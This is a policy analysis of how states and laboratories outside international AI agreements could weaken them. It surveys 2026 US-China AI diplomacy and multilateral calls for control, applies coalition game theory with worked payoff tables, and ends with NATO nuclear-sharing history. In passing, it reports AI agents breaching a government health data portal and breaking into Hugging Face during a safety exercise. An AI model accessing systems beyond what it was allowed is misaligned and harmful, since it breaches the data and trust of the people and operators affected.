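# Keeping excluded states and laboratories from undermining international AI agreements

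## Who is left out of AI agreements and what they can do about it

In an international AI agreement, states or AI companies accept common rules on how they build, test, use or share advanced systems. The rules may be legally binding or voluntary, and they may cover the models, the chips and data centres that the models need, or only what governments tell one another after an accident. Most such agreements begin with a few members. Those who do not join can build what the members have given up, help others build it, or benefit from the added safety without following the rules. Earlier negotiators faced the same problem with nuclear weapons and with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

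Suppose the United States and China agreed that no company on their territory would train an AI model with more than a set amount of *compute*, the processing power (mainly specialised chips in data centres) used to train and run models. The two governments would be the *parties*, because they took on the obligation. France, Kenya and every other state would be *outsiders*, because the agreement affects them but they had no part in the decision and have not joined. A laboratory, meaning a company that develops AI models, can also be an outsider.

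*Defection* is doing what the agreement restricts. China would defect if it let a company train above the cap. France would also defect if it funded such a training run when the parties had counted on it to hold back. *Free-riding* is milder. A state free-rides when it benefits from the lower risk that the cap brings but bears none of the burden. A cap can survive many free-riders, but it may collapse after one defection by a state able to build *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time.

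The two governments could try to keep the support of France and Kenya through a *consultative body*, a forum where outsiders would learn how the cap was working and give their views on it, but would not vote on its level. Or they could sign a *side arrangement* with one outsider. For example, the United Arab Emirates would get access to the parties' best models in return for refusing to host any training run above the cap.

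A government can be a party to one agreement and an outsider to another. As of late 2026, the leaders of some twenty countries have signed a call for international control of frontier AI, but neither the United States nor China has signed it. The United States and China have set up a dialogue that excludes all twenty of those countries.

### Why agreements start small

Two governments can usually agree faster than twenty. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, held about eight hours of talks in New York, partly on how to notify each other of AI incidents, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. Their presidents adopted the idea within the week. But they moved quickly partly because they settled so little, and larger groups can also sign a text in a day when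 it requires nothing of them, so the example is weaker evidence for small groups than it seems.

Secrecy is probably the better argument for limiting membership. A government that warns another about an AI incident has to reveal what its systems did and, by implication, what they can do. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the durability of the US-China channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Each additional member is another place where that information can leak. Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and each new member would have to adopt such rules too.

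A cap on frontier training restrains only the few actors able to train a frontier model, almost all of them companies in the United States or China. Adding a country with no such company therefore brings little immediate restraint. The companies are also at similar stages of development. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, said on 30 November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

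Wider membership may add a good deal later, because a small agreement has two drawbacks. The first is limited coverage, since a cap that binds two territories does nothing about chips, data centres and researchers anywhere else. The second is weaker legitimacy. The Tribune complains that the US-China channel may lower the risk of miscalculation between two capitals but does nothing to "verify, standardise or include". It also warns that talks about strategic stability could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone, with the other 191 members of the United Nations only listening.

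India has argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capability between countries. It has interests of its own here. It belongs to Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on technology and supply chains, and has stayed out of WAICO, China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. But the complaint matters in practice whoever makes it, because a government that believes a rule exists to keep it behind has a motive to build what the rule restricts, or to rent space to somebody who will. The Tribune advises India to use the rivalry between the United States and China as leverage now, before they settle between themselves what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold".

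### What different outsiders could do

The harm an outsider can do depends on whether it has a laboratory near the frontier, a hardware component that nobody else makes, sites for data centers, or only a population affected by the results.

Near-rivals are outsiders that can build frontier models or could do so soon. They are the only outsiders able to break an agreement alone, and they can do it without overtaking the parties, by coming close enough that the parties no longer feel safe keeping to its limits. In 2026, China would be the clearest example if the United States adopted a limit by itself. Amodei proposed several such limits on 30 November. He asked Congress to let the government halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily, and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train the next ones. He added that Anthropic had delayed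 pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks. American laws of this kind would slow American companies without restricting Chinese laboratories.

How close China is to the United States in AI is debatable. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent put Chinese chipmakers "probably many years behind", according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both could be right, because a country can lag in chips and still build strong models with the chips it has. Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A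 close rival outside an agreement can therefore weaken it before building anything, because its existence can be used to argue against restraint.

If the United States and China both joined an agreement, few close rivals would remain outside it. France, home of the developer Mistral AI, may be one, but no third country is likely to reach the frontier of AI quickly without chips from a supply chain that the agreement's members influence.

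Some excluded states matter because they supply essential equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. This makes the Netherlands far more important to a limit on compute than its AI laboratories alone would, but it has no seat in the US-China dialogue. The Netherlands could not break such a limit alone, because it would need a customer willing to make chips with the machines and a laboratory willing to train models on them. But an agreement that relied on controlling the supply of chips would be hard to enforce without Dutch help.

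Raw materials give similar leverage. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that the suspension would expire later in November, just as Beijing was threatening countermeasures against new American chip controls. But a supplier loses leverage once its customers learn to make the part themselves. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced American AI chip that China may buy under licence, as Chinese companies try to build their own.

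Host countries offer land, electricity and a legal address. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, with new rules that cover data centres in host countries outside China where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Washington evidently thought this route worth closing because it gives Chinese entities computing power without the chips entering China. A host cannot break an agreement alone either, because it needs a tenant and chips that somebody else makes and can stop selling. The problem would be worse if a whole laboratory moved there, with its staff and methods, to escape a limit at home, because the host would then be well on the way to becoming a near-rival.

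Most countries have none of these things and mainly bear the effects of what others build. Australia, for example, says that an agent made by OpenAI (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) breached a government health data portal in 2026. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, on why such states want a say: "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation". These states also depend on models from elsewhere, as a cut-off of foreign access in June 2026 showed. They cannot break an agreement by building what it restricts, either alone or together, but they can free-ride, decline to report incidents, or treat the rules as merely a private bargain between the powerful.

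The categories overlap. The Netherlands supplies machines and is also affected by AI, and a Gulf state with enough data centres and money might one day try to build at the frontier. A designer deciding where to focus would start with near-rivals, then look for pairs of suppliers and hosts that could together produce another near-rival.

### The US-China dialogue and its incident channel

The nearest thing to an agreement between the two leading powers dates from President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's account of the outcome. The two governments would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet next by November, along with a bilateral channel for communication about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is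 the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Elsewhere the word usually means systems far more capable than people.)

Neither government said what sort of incident would justify using the channel, or what they would have to tell each other. The Tribune compares it with the Cold War hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The experts VOA interviewed had different incidents in mind. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on cases that do serious physical or economic damage, and gave the example of a hospital forced to close because an AI system had accidentally attacked its computers. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research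 from deliberate attacks.

The choice of trigger makes a large practical difference. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo's trigger would cover that case, but under Chan's the American government might well have had nothing to report.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was working. The dialogue includes no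 commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). That article is a second-hand summary of the same speech, but it is consistent with everything else on record.

President Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was their third meeting of the year, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described a friendly meeting that left disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. The main AI result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

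The agreement amounts to less than the headlines implied. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains it. Bessent's wording also shifted during the interview from "any military decisions" to "no major military operation", which is a very different promise. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer version from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The official Chinese summary of the meeting added a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, without detail.

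VOA's report on the outcome gives neither a starting date for the incident channel nor a threshold for its use. The presidents announced no limits on training, compute or model capability. Trump said during the same trip that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Before Shenzhen, McGuire thought the limited results of September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, and so far he looks right. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

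### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Other governments have asked for wider arrangements. On 21 September, days before Xi reached Washington, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a one-page statement at the United Nations, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders who signed it want companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation, and they want members of the United Nations to explore a new institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

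The launch list has 22 names, two of them from Finland. They are leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. The countries range from Germany, Canada and Australia to Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. That may reflect one new signature, or the two Finns counted as two countries. The statement is still open to other leaders, but 21 is the highest count reported so far, so "20 or 21" is the safer description.

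Which countries did not sign matters more than the exact number of signatories. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed, and The Tribune adds South Korea. In the terms used above, the Call brings together likely hosts, one indispensable supplier and many states that bear the effects, but it lacks the United States and China, the two powers whose laboratories it is about. Signing would have committed them to little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency or testing regime, and names no thresholds.

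France produced its own text seven weeks later. President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants on 9 November, some by video, and the meeting ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September statement as part of its groundwork. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Emirati newspaper report, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the six states that signed it. Five of them had already signed the September Call. Bessent and the leaders of Japan and Britain took part in the discussion, but none of their countries is on the newspaper's list.

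Companies were the main addition to the signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all signed. Developers promised to publish what they know of their systems' capabilities and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, and to set up ways of shutting them down, according to the Paraguayan newspaper report *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (ABC Color, 2026). Three American companies have therefore made voluntary promises under a declaration that their own government has not joined. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks teeth. This seems right, because a company that broke its word would lose some reputation, but the published commitments specify no other penalty.

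Pressure for harder limits is growing inside the United States. On the day of Amodei's proposals, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. American lawmakers have not yet acted on these demands, and no Chinese counterpart has offered to match them. As of the end of November 2026, no binding agreement between the United States and China limits AI development. Arrangements for states and laboratories outside such an agreement are therefore still proposals, and the evidence on whether they would work has to come from theory and from agreements about other technologies.

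## Calculating what it takes to win an outsider's cooperation

Economists first studied this problem among companies. When producers form a cartel, they sell less to raise the price. Producers outside the cartel sell at the higher price without cutting back, so they earn more than the members. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) described the consequence by quoting the economist George Stigler, who said that anyone promoting a merger can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

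Most of the theory concerns pollution treaties, where each country gains from everybody's restraint but pays only for its own, so it can benefit without joining. An agreement to restrain AI has the same weakness if the safety it brings reaches everyone. The theory helps answer how large such an agreement will grow without help and how much the parties would have to offer an outsider to join.

### Which coalitions hold together

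A coalition is *internally stable* if no member would do better by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would do better by joining. A *stable coalition* is both. The definitions come from d'Aspremont and colleagues, who saw that Stigler's point was incomplete. A company that quits a cartel makes the cartel smaller and the price lower, so it earns less than outsiders earn today and may do no better than if it had stayed. They proved that a finite number of identical firms can always form at least one stable cartel, though it may be small. In their worked example, the only stable size was three, however many more firms the industry had.

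In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) applied the same tests to treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. He concluded that such treaties do little to improve matters when many countries share the resource. In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) likewise found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

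### An example with ten countries

The reason is easiest to see in a numerical example. Barrett (1995) worked through a case with ten identical countries in *The economics of international agreements*, a paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The payoffs used here are his divided by 400, to keep the numbers simple.

Each country decides how far to restrain itself. A unit of restraint by any country is worth 1 to all ten. A country that restrains itself by x units gives up x²/2, so it gives up little for the first units and more for later ones.

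A country acting alone stops at one unit of restraint, because it would lose more from a second than the 1 it would gain. If all ten act alone, total restraint is 10 and each country gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If all ten act together, they count the benefit of each unit to the whole group, so each country restrains itself by 10 units. Total restraint is then 100, and each country gets 100 − 50 = 50.

Suppose only k countries form a coalition. Each member restrains itself by k units, because it counts the benefit to all k members. Each other country still restrains itself by one unit. A member's payoff is k²/2 − k + 10, and an outsider's is k² − k + 9.5.

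| Members (k) | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | Total for all ten | Gain to a member from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 9.5 | 95 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 235 | 4 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 347 | 12 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 500 | 31.5 |

The last column shows how much a member of a coalition of k countries would gain by leaving, which is (k − 1)(k − 3)/2. A member of a coalition of four gets 14, but would get 15.5 as an outsider beside the remaining three. It gains 1.5 by leaving, so a coalition of four is unstable. In a coalition of three, the gain is zero. Barrett assumes that a country indifferent between joining and staying out will join, which makes three the stable size.

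Three countries acting together raise the total from 95 to 143. Full cooperation would raise it to 500, so the three achieve about 12 per cent of the possible improvement.

The coalition stays small because it can punish a member that leaves only mildly. The remaining k − 1 countries each reduce their restraint by one unit, so the leaver loses k − 1. It loses another k − 1 by reducing its own restraint, but it saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs, and that saving grows much faster with k than the total loss does. A country leaving a group of four loses 6 and saves 7.5, while a country leaving a group of ten loses 18 and saves 49.5.

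The number three depends on the formulas used for costs and benefits. With other formulas, Barrett obtained stable coalitions of two countries, none, or any number up to all of them. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) reviewed three decades of such models in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* and found that coalitions typically have two or three members when countries have no extra incentive to join. Barrett (1998) found in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that the limit varies with the problem, so three countries can be too many in one case and 200 few enough in another.

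In Barrett's models, large coalitions hold mainly where cooperation adds little to what countries would have done anyway, and this finding is more robust than any particular number. The theory therefore predicts the long list of signatures on an undemanding text such as the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. That list is little evidence of how many governments would sign a binding limit.

### Does repetition solve the problem?

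Governments deal with each other year after year, so they can punish a defection later. Suppose all ten countries restrain themselves by 10 units each year and threaten to go back to one unit permanently if any country cheats. A cheater gets a payoff of 90.5 instead of 50 in the first year, and 9.5 in every year after that. Cheating does not leave a country better off as long as it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. Barrett's FAO paper shows that this threshold is the same however many countries take part.

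The threat of permanent punishment is weak because carrying it out would also hurt the nine injured countries. Once one country has cheated, all ten would gain by forgiving the offence and starting again, and a potential cheater can foresee this. Barrett therefore allowed only punishments that the injured countries would want to carry out, and large agreements again became hard to sustain. In one simulation of rich countries sharing the cost of conservation, 71 countries could sustain full cooperation when it was worth almost nothing (a total of 0.02 for a group of twenty), but no more than three could when it was worth 1,823.

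A more optimistic school assumes that an agreement collapses entirely if one member leaves. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasted this "grand stable coalition" view with the "small stable coalitions" of Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco. Under the optimistic assumption, a country in the ten-country example would fall to 9.5 if it left the full coalition, so it would stay. The two schools disagree about what the remaining members would do, and governments might well prefer a smaller agreement to none. This disagreement doesn't matter for an agreement with only two members, such as a limit agreed by the United States and China alone, because no agreement is left if one of them leaves. Their difficulty would be with the outsiders they need to add.

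### Paying a fourth country to join

Three countries in a coalition want a fourth to join. The fourth country's payoff is 15.5 outside the coalition and would be 14 inside, so it needs 1.5 to make joining worthwhile. Its entry would raise each existing member's payoff from 11.5 to 14, a gain of 7.5 for the three together. They can pay the fourth country 1.5 and still gain 6.

If the three cannot leave, the deal works, and they could recruit more members. Expanding to five would bring them 18 and require paying 4 to each of the two newcomers, leaving a surplus of 10, the most they can get. At seven members, the payments would use up the whole gain.

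If the three are free to leave, the deal fails. Suppose each contributes 0.5 towards the fourth country's payment and ends up with 13.5. Any one of them could then get 15.5 by leaving. Dividing the money differently would not help, because the four members have 56 between them and would need 62 for each to get as much as it could by leaving.

In Carraro and Siniscalco's model, too, payments financed from the gains of cooperation can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment. In *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, Petrakis and Xepapadeas also began with countries that could commit themselves, and worked out when these countries could pay the others to join a stable coalition.

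*Members, Joiners, Free-Riders, Supporters* (Ansink and Withagen, 2016) quotes the economist Michael Finus's objection to this approach, that "assuming enough commitment, any problem of cooperation can trivially be solved". He is right that a theory about agreements without an enforcer cannot simply assume that members will stay, but commitment comes in degrees. A government may have to repeal a law, write off an investment or pay a fee before it can leave, and Grabisch and colleagues found that a cost of leaving can produce larger stable coalitions. In the example, an exit cost of 2 would be enough to keep the three original members in after they had paid the fourth.

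Countries that stay outside a coalition can also pay others to join it. Ansink and Withagen modelled such countries, which they call *supporters*, and compared them with governments that help fund peacekeeping while others send troops. In their model, supporters make the stable coalition larger and leave every group of countries better off. However, they knew of no environmental treaty to which non-members had given such money. For AI, this role would suit rich states that have no frontier laboratory and therefore little AI development of their own to restrain.

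### Why payments can reward hold-outs

A government that expects to be paid to cooperate later has a reason not to cooperate now. *Incentives to participate in an international environmental agreement* (Hoel and Schneider, 1997) models this incentive. In the model, some countries commit to cutting emissions without compensation, then pay each remaining country just enough to cover its net cost of cutting emissions too.

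In the ten-country example, paying outsiders gives members a reason to leave. Three members would find it worthwhile to pay each of the seven outsiders 4.5 to raise its restraint from one unit to four, because each member's payoff would rise from 11.5 to 22. But each outsider would get 33.5, because it is compensated for its own effort and also benefits from the effort of the other six. A member that left the group of three would get 25.5 instead of 22, so the coalition shrinks to two.

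Hoel and Schneider added a penalty for staying outside, such as disapproval or lost trade, that grows as more countries join. This penalty alone can build a large coalition, but the prospect of being paid to cooperate can then break it up.

| Countries in the world | Members without payments | Members with payments |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 14 | 3 |
| 100 | 54 | 3 |

Payments also made the environment worse in most of these cases. In one example, twenty countries emitted 20 units in total and would ideally have cut that by 90 per cent. Fourteen members brought the total down to 10.9 units without payments, whereas three members paying everyone else brought it down only to 16.5. The twenty countries would have done better if the members had ruled out payments from the start.

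The force of the objection depends on what payments would displace. In the simpler ten-country example, where staying outside carries no penalty, payments shrink the coalition from three to two but raise total restraint from 16 units to 28, because the outsiders do more than the lost member did. Payments are therefore most dangerous where many countries were about to join without being paid. That is not yet the case for AI, because the states that could do the most harm are under little pressure to join.

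Hoel and Schneider also assumed that countries had identical production and suffered identical damage from pollution. Real countries differ, so payments can achieve more, because those with most to lose can pay those with least. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, found that payments could buy more cooperation the more countries differed in the damage they suffered. Sælen, in *Side-payments*, simulated climate clubs using data on real countries' emissions, income and vulnerability. One or two large emitters could start a club that grew to cover a substantial share of world emissions, if the global benefits of cutting emissions were at least about three times the costs. Stable clubs were larger when new members also had to contribute to later payments. This rule would probably also discourage waiting, since a country that joined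 would have to help pay those that joined after it.

Differences between countries do not fully remove the problem. In *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, Finus (2008) reported that in a climate model with twelve world regions, no coalition was stable under the standard rules without payments. Dividing the gains according to national income made a coalition of the European Union and China stable, and raised the world's benefit over a century from 1,960 billion dollars to 2,942 billion. Full cooperation would have brought 6,031 billion, but it was not stable under any of the six ways of dividing the gains that Finus compared. Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues, in *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, also found that payments could not stabilise a coalition of the whole world, though smaller coalitions that were still useful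 might hold.

In Finus's comparison, shares based on income or current emissions supported more effective coalitions than shares based on population, equality or ability to pay. But they also favoured the rich and heavily polluting regions, which is awkward for anyone concerned with fairness. A similar formula for AI would give the most to governments that already have the most capability. India's complaint that AI rules must not freeze the existing gap would then apply to the payments as well as the limits.

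Members can also discourage hold-outs by making it risky to wait. In the ten-country example, the fourth country needs 1.5 to join, the fifth needs 4 and the tenth needs 31.5, so a country that can choose when to join will want to join last. Members could set a closing date, reduce the offer over time or require their approval for new members. In Finus's model, giving existing members a veto over newcomers made some coalitions stable even without payments, because it kept out countries whose entry would have driven others away. However, a closing date has the same weakness as permanent punishment, because a patient outsider knows that members would still gain by reopening the offer after the date passes.

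### When one outsider can cause the whole harm

In the standard example, one country's restraint can make up for another's, so ten units of restraint from France count as much as ten from China. That assumption works for carbon dioxide, but some AI dangers might come from a single laboratory building a system it cannot control. Restraint by everyone else would then achieve little.

Suppose one outsider would gain 12 by building such a system, after allowing for the danger to itself, while nine other countries would each lose 10, or 90 in total. Any total payment to the outsider between 12 and 90 could then leave all ten better off. The outsider also cannot free-ride in the usual sense, because if it builds the system, there is no safety left for it to enjoy.

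The outsider needs only 12 to cooperate, but its cooperation is worth 90 to the others, so it has great bargaining power and may hold out for far more. If there are two such outsiders, each could destroy the whole benefit, so each could demand nearly 90. Together, their demands could reach nearly twice what the agreement is worth.

The nine countries would also have to agree on who pays. None of them would pay 12 alone to avoid a loss of 10, and each would prefer that the other eight pay. Barrett made this point in his FAO paper about rain forests, where rich countries wanted poorer ones to conserve species. Each rich country benefited from whatever the others paid, so each could free-ride on the fund. In one version of his model, no group of payers was stable, whatever its size.

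Parties to an agreement that faces a near-rival of this kind should therefore agree how to divide the cost before they make an offer. They also have reason to keep the number of indispensable outsiders small, for instance by not depending on a single supplier.

### When each side would hold back if the other did

Payment may be unnecessary where both sides would rather avoid a race than win one. For example, two governments might each get 10 if both hold back and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0.

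A government will hold back if it is sure the other will too, because a payoff of 10 is better than 8, but it will race if it expects the other to race, because 4 is better than 0. Each will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Money does little here unless it also builds trust, so the useful investments are those that let each side see what the other is doing, such as inspections and early warning.

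If a government racing alone gets 12 instead of 8, and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is better whatever the other side does. The two governments are then in a *prisoners' dilemma*. Inspection alone cannot solve this, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still race. It would need a payment or a penalty worth more than 2 before mutual trust would be enough to keep it from racing.

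The two situations are hard to tell apart from the outside, since distrustful governments race in both. Scott Bessent's argument that American laboratories must keep their lead could fit either one. He may think that leading is worth more than shared restraint, or he may not believe that China would stop. Changing what each side stands to gain would address the first belief, and better verification would address the second. A designer who guesses wrong could spend a great deal on access for a rival that only wanted proof of compliance, or build an inspection system for one that would cheat anyway.

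### The participation condition

Whatever the game, an outsider will cooperate only if what it gets by doing so is worth at least what it gains by going its own way. This *participation condition* can be written as

qa + v + r + p ≥ g

All terms except q have to be in the same unit, and each measures a difference between cooperating and refusing. The values below were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real country.

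| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| a | The access offered, for example to models or compute | 5 |
| q | The outsider's confidence that the parties will honour the offer, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| v | The value of having a voice | 1 |
| r | The danger that the outsider spares itself by cooperating | 3 |
| p | The penalty it expects for refusing | 2 |
| g | The gain from going alone | 10 |

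With these values, the left side is 4 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 10, and the condition just holds. If confidence falls to 0.5, the access is worth 2.5 to the outsider. The left side drops to 8.5 and the condition fails, although the parties have not changed their offer. To make up the difference through access alone, they would have to raise it from 5 to 8.

The formula also applies to the fourth country in the earlier example. It would save 7.5 in costs by staying out, so g is 7.5. Joining would spare it 6 units of harm, half through its own restraint and half because the other members would do more. It would gain no voice by joining and face no penalty for staying out, so the payment must cover the remaining 1.5. If the country thought there was only an even chance that the members would keep their promise to pay, they would have to offer 3.

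The formula assumes that access (a) is independent of the gain from going alone (g), but for AI the two may be linked. Access to a strong model, or to the knowledge behind it, might help the outsider build its own, so raising a could also raise g. Stafford and Trager have modelled this kind of trade, in which a leader shares knowledge to persuade a rival not to race. Letting the outsider use a system without learning how to reproduce it avoids part of the problem.

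The parties must also gain more from the outsider's cooperation than they lose by granting it access and a voice and by threatening a penalty. Otherwise, even an offer that satisfies the outsider will not last long after it is signed.

Some terms are much easier to estimate than others. Access is probably the easiest, because computing power and model use have market prices, though an outsider may value independence more than those prices reflect. A voice is hard to value, but it alone is unlikely to decide the matter for a country that could build a frontier model.

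Confidence depends on the parties' record and on their domestic politics. The cut-off of foreign access to models in June 2026 gave governments a reason to lower their estimate of q. Penalties must also be credible. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a treaty must enforce participation but that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The value of p is therefore the announced penalty multiplied by the chance that the parties would impose it, so a severe penalty that they are unlikely to impose can produce a lower p than a modest one that they probably would.

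The danger spared, r, is even harder to estimate. There is no agreed measure of how much a given limit on AI reduces the risk of disaster, and the calculation depends on the outsider's own opinion. A government will put r near zero if it thinks the danger is exaggerated, if it expects the parties to cheat, or if it believes their restraint will protect it anyway, which is ordinary free-riding. The parties can try to change these beliefs with evidence, but they cannot substitute their own estimate of r for the outsider's.

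The gain from going alone, g, is probably the hardest term to estimate. It depends on what future systems will be able to do and on whether the outsider could build them. The outsider knows more about its own plans than the parties do and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. The estimate must also include any better offer the outsider expects to get by refusing. If it sees an even chance of terms worth 4 more next year, g rises from 10 to 12, and an offer that was just enough before is now too low. New capabilities could raise g again after the outsider joins, giving it a reason to leave.

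It is therefore unsafe to plan on a single value for g. A designer would do better to take the highest plausible value, say 14 in the example, and work out how to close the gap. Complete confidence would raise the left side only to 11, so the remaining 3 would have to come from more access, a more credible penalty or a change in how the outsider sees the danger.

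## Consultative bodies that give outsiders a voice but no vote

The value of a voice is hard to measure, but one well-documented case suggests what it can achieve. In the 1960s, the European members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a military alliance with the United States and Canada, relied on American nuclear weapons that only the American president could release. West Germany belonged to the alliance but was an outsider to this decision, on which its survival might depend. The United States gave it a seat in a consultative body, the Nuclear Planning Group. West Germany never built a nuclear bomb, though scholars disagree about how much the seat contributed to that outcome.

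### What West Germany and Italy wanted

By 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. A host government had to agree to the deployment, American forces kept custody, and allied units could arm their aircraft and missiles with the warheads only after the president had released them (Alberque, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, 2017).

In *The Special Committee* (1966), Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, concluded that the allies who wanted more had two motives, security and prestige. His secret paper is dated 22 September, the day before defence ministers met in Rome to discuss a permanent consultative body.

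Europeans doubted that an American president would use nuclear weapons to defend them if the Soviet Union could then destroy American cities. West Germany also worried that the weapons would be used. It lay on the front line, so an exchange of tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range and meant for the battlefield, would devastate its territory. It wanted a say in when and where the alliance would use them.

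As for prestige, West Germany was the only one of the alliance's four leading powers without a nuclear role, since Britain and France had their own bombs. Italy also wanted to join any new nuclear body, but Hughes thought its main concern was keeping its place in important NATO organisations.

Washington was worried about the spread of nuclear weapons in general. In February 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy that eight more countries would have them within ten years. Hughes did not expect West Germany to be one of the eight. It had formally promised not to make nuclear weapons, and breaking that promise would have angered both its allies and the Soviet Union. Since West Germany was unlikely to build nuclear weapons anyway, no consultative body deserves much credit for preventing it.

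### The failed Multilateral Force

The United States first tried to share the weapons themselves. In December 1960 it proposed a Multilateral Force, a nuclear force that the allies would own and operate together. By February 1963 Kennedy had settled on surface ships with mixed-nationality crews. West Germany would have helped decide when and where to use the force, but the United States would have kept a veto. The United States hoped that West Germany would be satisfied with a share in this force instead of a bomb of its own.

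The plan divided the allies: Britain preferred bombers and submarines and was suspicious of West German involvement, while France objected to stronger American leadership. Soviet leaders feared that mixed crews were a step towards a West German bomb. According to Alberque, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy in the autumn of 1963 that Moscow would sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons if the United States dropped the force. A concession meant to keep West Germany cooperating was alienating the Soviet Union, whose cooperation mattered more.

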